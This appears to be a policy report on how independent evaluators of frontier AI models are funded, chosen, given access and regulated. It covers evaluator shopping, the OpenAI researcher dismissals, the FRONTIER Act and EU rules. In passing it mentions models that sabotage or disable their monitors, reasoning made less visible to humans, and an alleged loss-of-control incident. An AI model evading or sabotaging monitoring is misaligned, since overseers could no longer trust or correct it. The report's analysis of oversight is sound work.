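Anthropic pays one of its evaluators directly. In September it arranged for staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to test its safeguards and assess its models' alignment. Anthropic said it would fund this because the work was urgent and no settled system of independent funding existed. Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

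Arthur Andersen's work for Enron is an uncomfortable precedent. The firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while also auditing it (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Faculty's parent company, Accenture, earns more when businesses trust Anthropic's products, though nothing suggests that Faculty's staff will go easy on Anthropic. Anthropic's proposed law would exclude evaluators with a financial interest in the developer, and Accenture probably would not qualify. Anthropic says that in the long term, funding for reviews should come from pooled or government sources.

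### Who chooses the evaluator, the scope and the access

Evaluator shopping can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability in a model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that picks one at random gets a clean report 30% of the time. A developer that tries all five and publishes only the most favourable result has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one clean report. A developer could get part of the same advantage by learning which evaluator is least thorough and always hiring it. Confidential contracts would make either practice hard to detect.

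A developer can also choose a strict evaluator and then give it too little time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for five business days before release and reduced its plans to fit, but got only four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice of a test before release.

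Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, says AI companies have so much bargaining power that they can almost dictate terms to evaluators. An evaluator's only real choice, he says, is which terms to refuse as beneath its dignity. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

OpenAI's November agreements fit his description fairly well. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team and chooses which employees the team can meet. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The terms also vary by evaluator. Apollo gets four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes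 a six-week visit to study the company's alignment tests. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's main points about scope and access come from the announcements.

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to vet anyone who will see its unreleased models and source code. But a company could use the same power to exclude reviewers for their opinions, and outsiders could not tell the difference. Charnock and colleagues want developers to give a specific reason whenever they refuse access to information. Developers could also give a specific reason when they reject a reviewer, and evaluators could publish the number of rejections.

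### Who decides what the public reads

Few developers would now openly claim a right to suppress a bad review, so the disputes are about redaction and delay. Apollo, for example, can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions. In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

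Delaying publication of a weakness until it is fixed is normal in computer security. If an evaluator finds a trick that disables a developer's monitoring, publishing it immediately would help attackers, and possibly misbehaving models too. But the delay needs a time limit that the developer can't extend by itself, or the developer could hold back a finding by not fixing the problem. An evaluator can often announce that a serious weakness exists without explaining how to exploit it.

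Brundage and colleagues would let a company see a draft and correct factual errors, but not influence the conclusions. The two can be hard to separate when the dispute is over a judgement, such as how much a failed safeguard mattered. Publishing the developer's objection next to the evaluator's finding would let readers see both.

### Who hires whom

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she left in 2022 and founded METR, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. She told Time that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside it. METR works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and it has disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

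Robin Bloomfield, who helped found the safety consultancy Adelard and previously worked on nuclear safety, thinks such overlap is hard to avoid because people with the necessary expertise have usually crossed paths in their careers. Under its new conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs the skills a project needs against the risk of bias. This is a realistic compromise, but it leaves METR to judge its own conflicts of interest.

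The other risk is that reviewers hope to work for the company they are reviewing. Koivula and Tlaie compare them to regulators who later join firms they used to oversee. They also point out that evaluators who come from AI companies may still own shares they can't yet sell. Such an evaluator could lose money by publishing a damaging report, even if the developer pays them nothing.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

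The best experimental evidence about companies choosing and paying their own auditors comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment run with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator.

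The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent other technical staff to repeat some of the measurements, a procedure called a *back-check*.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for reports that agreed more closely with the back-checks.

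Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was breaking the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

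Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one. Since the firms were the same, this is strong evidence that the incentives caused much of the false reporting.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Adopting only the central fund may not produce the full effect. The back-checks may have been essential, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no risk of being caught could save effort by inventing the readings.

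The lesson applies to AI only in part. A second technician can measure the same chimney and get a comparable reading, but AI evaluators often disagree in good faith, as they did about GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities in biology. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish polluters who failed an audit, and enough similar auditors to make random assignment easy. Gujarat's main problem was false reporting, whereas the greater danger with AI evaluators is that they look in the wrong places or have too little time, and random assignment would not have given SecureBio another 16 days.

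Back-checks may be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same checkpoint and read the same transcripts. In the example where each evaluator misses a danger 30% of the time, two evaluators with independent errors would both miss it 9% of the time. If they used the same methods, they would tend to miss the same things, and the figure could be close to 30%, so the second evaluator should also run some tests of its own.

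### Remedies

Most of the proposed remedies address one or two of the six questions, so they work better in combination.

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Payment by the company under review | Dependence on the industry as a whole |
| Random assignment | Evaluator shopping | Evaluators with different skills can't replace one another |
| Evaluator ratings | Work going to the most lenient evaluator | Secret evidence makes quality hard to judge |
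| Licensing | Unqualified evaluators, and no penalty for bad work | Developers can choose the most lenient licence holder |
| Conflict disclosure | Hidden financial and personal ties | The ties themselves |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job with the developer | Fewer people available for reviews |
| Publication rights | Suppressed or softened findings | Problems the evaluator never had a chance to find |
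| AEF-1 | Undisclosed conditions and too little time | Developers can ignore a voluntary standard |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each large developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Based on 2025 figures, they estimate that this would raise $10 million to $50 million per company, or $50 million to $250 million from five companies. The fund, rather than the developer, would select and pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating evaluators after a set period so that none becomes attached to one developer.

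The design depends on who runs the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, start it and that an independent non-profit administer it with input from civil society. Industry money would raise the same concern about influence as at FINRA. An evaluator paid by the whole industry could criticise one company freely but might hesitate to conclude that all of them should stop. A compulsory levy would help, because a company could not stop paying after a bad report. Even then, a developer could refuse to admit the fund's chosen evaluator unless the law gave the evaluator a right of entry.

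Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign the best-rated ones to developers, especially in high-stakes cases. Because evaluators vary in quality, rating them first would make random assignment safer. But developers can redact much of an evaluator's reasoning, as Anthropic did with METR's November report on the pace of its research. The agency would need to read the full report, because if it rated only the public version, it could mark an evaluator down for the developer's redactions.

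The shortage of specialists limits random assignment more seriously. A biosecurity group, for example, cannot review whether a model sabotages its monitors. If only two organisations can do a particular review, choosing between them at random makes little difference, and the developer may already work with both. Brundage and colleagues propose combining expertise through consortia and subcontracting, which would allow an agency to choose a lead evaluator at random and have that evaluator recruit specialists.

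**Licensing and inspection.** Under Fathom's plan, published in June 2025, the government would license "independent verification organizations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depended on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence guards against this only if someone checks the holder's work and can revoke the licence. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

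Back-checks and licences support each other. Suppose an evaluator gains *G* from a lenient report, and loses *L* if a back-check exposes it, which happens with probability *q*. The risk of exposure deters leniency only if *q* × *L* is greater than *G*. If back-checks catch one lenient report in five, the loss has to be more than five times the gain. Losing a licence would be a large enough loss for most evaluators, but a week of bad press might not be.

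Disclosure places little burden on reviewers and lets readers decide how far to trust a report. Anthropic proposes that evaluators certify their independence and possibly declare their funding, shares, board seats and employment ties. Cooling-off periods are more restrictive. Brundage and colleagues want them both for people moving from a developer to auditing and for people moving from auditing to a developer. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so strict rules could keep out many of the people who understand the systems best. A narrower rule would stop reviewers from assessing a company they had recently worked for, or joining one they had just reviewed, but leave them free to work elsewhere.

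OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosure, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and disclosure periods before publication. OpenAI therefore accepts that a voluntary programme needs such rules, but rules that a developer writes for each contract protect the public less than common rules would.

The AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to answer questions about their test conditions and conflicts of interest. Without it, the public might never have learned that SecureBio had only four days. But disclosure did not get SecureBio any more time. If every capable evaluator refused to work under conditions below a set minimum, evaluators would gain some of the bargaining power they lack. This would fail as soon as one credible evaluator accepted less, unless the law also required developers to meet the minimum.

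The evaluators also have interests. Conrad Stosz chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, and is head of governance at Transluce, which has accepted a six-week pilot with OpenAI. Brundage's co-authors include employees of several evaluators, and mandatory audits would increase demand for those organisations' work. The evaluators' experience is useful for writing a standard, but someone outside the field should approve it.

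A legal right to adequate access would probably strengthen reviewers' independence more than any of the other changes. METR had already solved much of the funding problem by refusing the companies' money, but OpenAI still allowed a narrower assessment than METR had requested.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees, who can tell them what to look for. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026 (date from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Balesni and Korbak say the company told them they were dismissed over their contact with outside safety organisations.

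Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also helped investigate it. Both had once worked for evaluators, and a 2025 paper they led on monitoring models' written reasoning lists Korbak at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo. During the summer, Balesni argued inside OpenAI for an industry agreement not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read.

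The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed. On 1 September The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI started a leak investigation, and Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected source. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help examine the Hugging Face records.

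OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny ever sharing any outside the company. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

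Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason for firing him only verbally, without details, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company said he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

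Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had failed to remove her access after she asked it to, and she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI rejected the researchers' account on 9 October. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Its spokeswoman later said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that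 using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The two accounts may describe the same conduct. Messaging an outside investigator through an unapproved app is contact with an evaluator, and it is also mishandling of information if the messages contain company secrets. Neither side has proved its case publicly. OpenAI has published no evidence of what the messages contained, and employers often have good reasons to keep such evidence private. The use of disappearing messages may also have destroyed evidence that could have cleared the researchers, although Korbak calls it a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

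Whoever is right, cautious employees will say little if they don't know which conversations could get them fired, and an evaluator may mistake their silence for an absence of problems. In a post on X quoted by CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may interact with auditors.

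OpenAI's November terms for Apollo provide rules, but no private way for employees to report a manager's mistake. Anthropic's proposed law would protect employees who report in good faith to the government or "other appropriate recipients", but it doesn't specify whether that includes evaluators. Lawmakers could fix this by explicitly listing evaluators as recipients.

The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not done so, and six weeks later it signed a new agreement with METR, though on the narrower terms.

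### Are developers writing rules that suit themselves?

The companies that would undergo review have also done much of the design work for it. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts, analysts and former government evaluators who think Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had a financial reason to look like the cautious leaders of the market. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks talk of existential risk also distracts from present harms such as the use of AI to kill people in war.

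The companies reply that they have acted as well as talked. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to its pause in training its most advanced models. A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but a company that sincerely fears its own technology may still prefer rules that leave it in control.

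The claim that the rules would burden smaller rivals is weaker, because both companies' proposed thresholds would exempt most small firms. The burden would fall most heavily on companies just above the threshold. If reviews and reports cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company at Anthropic's $500 million threshold but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Lawmakers could reduce this difference by charging developers in proportion to their size, as the pooled fund would.

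Defenders of the developers can also argue that companies had to start without official rules, since no US regulator has yet set any for these reviews. Trump has dismissed the need for new AI regulation, and the September accord left the arrangements to the companies. ITPro reports that California did sue OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But a lawsuit after the event does not establish how much access an evaluator should have, so the companies' contracts still determine that.

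It is fairer to test the charge by which controls the companies are willing to give up. Anthropic has proposed that the government could assign its evaluators at random, and has given up its veto over METR's conclusions. OpenAI has told a sponsor of a House bill that it supports the bill's provision for licensed verification organisations. Simple self-interest doesn't explain these positions well. But both companies still choose their own evaluators in their voluntary programmes, and neither has handed that choice to an independent fund, though each could do so without waiting for Congress.

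## What do laws and agreements already require?

As of early December 2026, no American law in force required anyone outside the company to examine a frontier model before its release. The June executive order offers federal vetting for up to a month before launch, but developers can decline it (Newsday, 2026). Europe comes closest to a binding rule. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to outside evaluation before placing a model on the European market, with two exceptions.

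The American measures mostly require reviews at set intervals rather than before each release. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add reviews of the largest developers at least every six months. A company can easily release a model between reviews. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days apart. At that pace, a company would release four or five models between annual audits. Even a thorough, accurate and favourable audit would not mean that an outsider had tested the company's next model.

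| Rule | Is outside review required? | When? | By whom? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, with two exceptions | Before a model goes on the EU market | Qualified evaluators the developer appoints | Fines or restrictions if the developer breaches the AI Act |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No, but developers must disclose any | – | – | Fines for breaking the disclosure duties |
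| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | – | – | Fines for breaking the disclosure duties |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, an audit of compliance | Every year | Third party the developer hires | The audit clause does not delay a release |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (September 2026) | No, they deal with the reviewers | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Yes, for large developers | Every year, and at least every six months for the largest | Auditor, plus a licensed organisation for the largest | Daily fines; emergency orders in extreme cases |
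| White House Accord (September 2026) | Promised | Left to the companies | Outside auditor | None specific to the accord |

### The European Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the testers may be company employees or outsiders. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold Anthropic later proposed for the United States.

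The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Signatories must finish their risk assessment before putting the model on the market, so this counts as pre-release review. But the developer still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office but does not need the office's approval to launch.

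Signatories can skip the outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

The exception for similar models makes sense for minor updates, but the developer has to judge whether the models are similar, which can be hard without new tests. UK AISI, for example, got different results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. Whether the exception for failed searches applies can depend on the terms the developer offers. A company that offered four days of access and a restrictive contract might truthfully report that no reviewer accepted.

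Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. A signatory that ignored Appendix 3.5 would have to show in some other way that its evaluations were adequate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

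OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the clause on evaluators. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to evaluate its riskiest models, but it has made no commitment under the Code to use outside evaluators.

### Disclosure in California and New York, audits in Illinois

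California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

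These laws can still indirectly require outside review. If a company's framework promises an outside test before every launch, the company breaches its duty to follow the framework when it skips the test. But this gives companies a reason to promise less, because wording such as "as appropriate", which Anthropic and Google DeepMind use for external evaluations, is much harder to breach than a fixed commitment.

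Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in spring 2026, and Charnock and colleagues quote two of its provisions. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The developer must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements for large developers. The audit is the more substantial requirement, because describing an approach to outside testing does not commit a company to much.

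The framework determines what the audit can show. If a company promises only in-house tests, the auditor would confirm that the company ran them and would not need to run the model. Even that is useful, because a company could otherwise skip a test when a deadline was close.

California's SB 813, on designating independent assessors, and AB 1405, on AI auditors, address the supply of reviewers. Neither creates a general duty for developers to submit their models for review, but they could make a later duty to hire a reviewer easier to carry out.

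Anthropic supported the disclosure laws in all three states. OpenAI first warned against a patchwork of state rules, but now wants a federal law based on all three laws. It also endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill turns one part of the pair's June draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate measure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

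The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies, so Alphabet's revenue would count towards Google DeepMind's.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | None required, but each new model's report must disclose any |
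| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Annual audit of compliance with its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation, with a report at least every six months |

The bill's compute threshold is ten times Anthropic's and about thirty times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods allowed dangerous models to be trained with less compute than the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

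The annual auditor would check whether a developer had followed its framework, much as in Illinois. The licensed reviewer, which the bill calls an *independent verification organization* (IVO), would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards were good enough. This assessment would also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

The bill's standard for adequate mitigation is hard to apply. It requires enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model that would bring $20 billion in benefits could carry a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. At a 3% chance, the expected loss would be $30 billion and the model would fail. The reviewer would have to know whether the probability of disaster was above or below 2%,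 and current tests can't estimate it nearly that precisely.

**From report to response.** Each assessment would follow a fixed timetable:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
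4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. It also publishes its own summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

The IVO could ask for unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems, and would have to disclose any important limits on what it saw. These rights are much stronger than those most evaluators have now.

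The bill also provides a way to settle disputes over redactions, which Anthropic's framework lacks. The Under Secretary could read the full report and decide whether a redaction was justified. Only the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could request this review. The IVO could not, although it would know best what the redactions had removed.

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It could hire specialist subcontractors but would remain responsible for their work. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks the bill would create a market of verifiers that attracts former AI company engineers, insurance experts and staff from AI safety institutes. The foundation traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's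 Jack Clark, in which private regulators would compete to meet goals set by the government.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives IVOs a strong incentive not to approve everything. It may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

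Lawsuits would put little extra pressure on licensed IVOs to review carefully. An IVO could be liable for a catastrophe only if the plaintiff proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, perhaps few organisations would accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But this protection makes the risk of losing the licence the main safeguard against careless reviews.

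Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way warns that IVOs could become rubber stamps because the companies they review would pay them. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) treats this risk as a question of design, and the bill's conflict-of-interest rules partly address it. The bill bars developers from linking a compliance auditor's pay to the result, but it has no equivalent rule for IVOs and leaves the details of their independence to later regulations. A developer would also choose its own IVO from among the licence holders, so it could still shop for a lenient one.

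### Would the bill require a check before release?

The bill, at least in its July form, would not require independent review before release. A developer would have to publish a report before or at the launch of each new model, but it would write that report itself. Sexton's main criticism is that the bill doesn't require anyone, in government or at an independent verification organization (IVO), to decide before a launch whether to block the model.

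An IVO might still examine a model before release. It would assess the developer continuously and could decide to report more often than every six months. If it concluded that new capabilities had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have to submit a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to monitor a significant change in risk. A diligent IVO with access to internal systems might well learn about a dangerous model weeks before the public did.

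But the developer would not have to wait for the result before launching the model. After a supplemental report, it would have up to 21 days to send the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion, and it could launch on the second day without missing that deadline.

If an IVO found that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending the model's development, release or internal use. Violating the section on these orders would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). But if a developer released a model that no outsider had examined, there would be no finding on which to base an order.

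The assessments would also take a long time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027 and the first licence came on the day the rules were due, a developer could wait until late August 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until February 2029.

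Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models for testing before offering them on the market.

### Where the bill stands

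The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced. By November, Trahan was rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

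Trahan published a summary on 19 November and promised the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the text had not appeared ten days later. It is therefore too early to say whether the new audit duties would apply before a release.

The November rewrite would also preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal one. The July version barred states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Under the rewrite, a state could presumably require outside testing before release even if Congress did not. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law was more protective. That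 comparison could be difficult when one law has stricter audits and the other requires faster incident reports.

Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised the July bill in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office for setting uniform standards instead of fifty different ones. The November version gives up part of that uniformity. OpenAI has told a sponsor that it supports the provision for licensed verifiers, but other developers' positions are less clear. The technology trade group CCIA wants one national standard and was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

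The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Fifty-six votes would be four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and Trump could veto the bill if it passed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

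### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on how the companies would police themselves. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it creates no legal duty to arrange a review. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might still face a deception case under ordinary consumer law.

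An auditor of internal controls might confirm that a company has a safety committee, that the committee meets and that staff follow its decisions, without testing what the company's next model can do. The accord could lead to pre-release review only if a company chose to interpret its commitment that way.

OpenAI has done the most under the accord's name, through its November agreements with four evaluators. But it announced them only a day before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, so the new assessments could not have informed that launch.

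Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October, but Amodei had promised embedded evaluators before the accord was signed, so the accord probably made little difference. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have announced anything comparable by early December.

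## Who should decide whether a model is released?

In the United States, the developer decides whether to release a model. As of early December 2026, no law required a company to wait for an outside reviewer before releasing a frontier model. Yet in June the government used export rules to force one model offline and a request to slow the launch of another. The dispute is therefore about who should have the final say and whether officials should have to follow written rules when they use a power they already seem to have.

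### Four candidates

The developer could make the final decision but have to publish the reviewer's findings, as OpenAI proposes. This is the quickest arrangement, and nobody knows the model better than the developer. But the developer also earns money from a launch, so it has a financial incentive to approve the release.

An industry-funded body could decide, as in the later stage of Hassabis's plan. It could afford to hire scarce experts, but it would need legal authority to keep an unwilling company out of the market.

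A government agency could decide whether a model is released. It can draw on classified intelligence about who might misuse the model, and it answers to elected officials, though they could also put political pressure on it.

The fourth possibility, which is one of the options in Anthropic's framework, is that an agency would have to ask a court to block a release. Judges are not AI experts, but the developer could respond to the evidence and the judge would have to give reasons. Anthropic's lawsuit against the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk gives some idea of how quickly courts act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic sued on 9 March, a judge temporarily blocked the label on 26 March, and the same judge gave a final ruling on 27 August. The temporary order took 17 days and the final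 ruling took 171, so a court could probably stop a dangerous release in time only through temporary orders.

### A warning on day 20

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator a new model and plans to release it 30 days later. On day 20, the evaluator reports that the model gives significant help with biological weapons and that its safeguards fail. The table shows what would happen next under each proposal.

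| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's June framework | Hassabis's plan, voluntary stage | Hassabis's plan, compulsory stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer do about the finding? | Publish it with a response | Publish a system card at release | Nothing | Pass the assessment before a US release |
| What if the review is unfinished on day 30? | It may release if the legal deadline has passed | It may release, but risks penalties if the law required that review | It may release | It may not release in the US, on a literal reading |
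| What if the developer disagrees? | It may release and explain why | It may release, then fight any penalty in court | It may release | Hassabis gives no route of appeal |
| Who has the final word? | The developer | The developer before launch, possibly an agency or court afterwards | The developer | The standards body |

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the model and Congress would set the deadline for the review. CAISI might recommend a stronger filter. If the deadline were 30 days and CAISI were still checking on day 30 whether the new filter worked, the developer could launch without penalty for the unfinished review, even after an early warning. The developer would still have a general duty to put appropriate safeguards in place, so a reckless launch could have legal consequences later.

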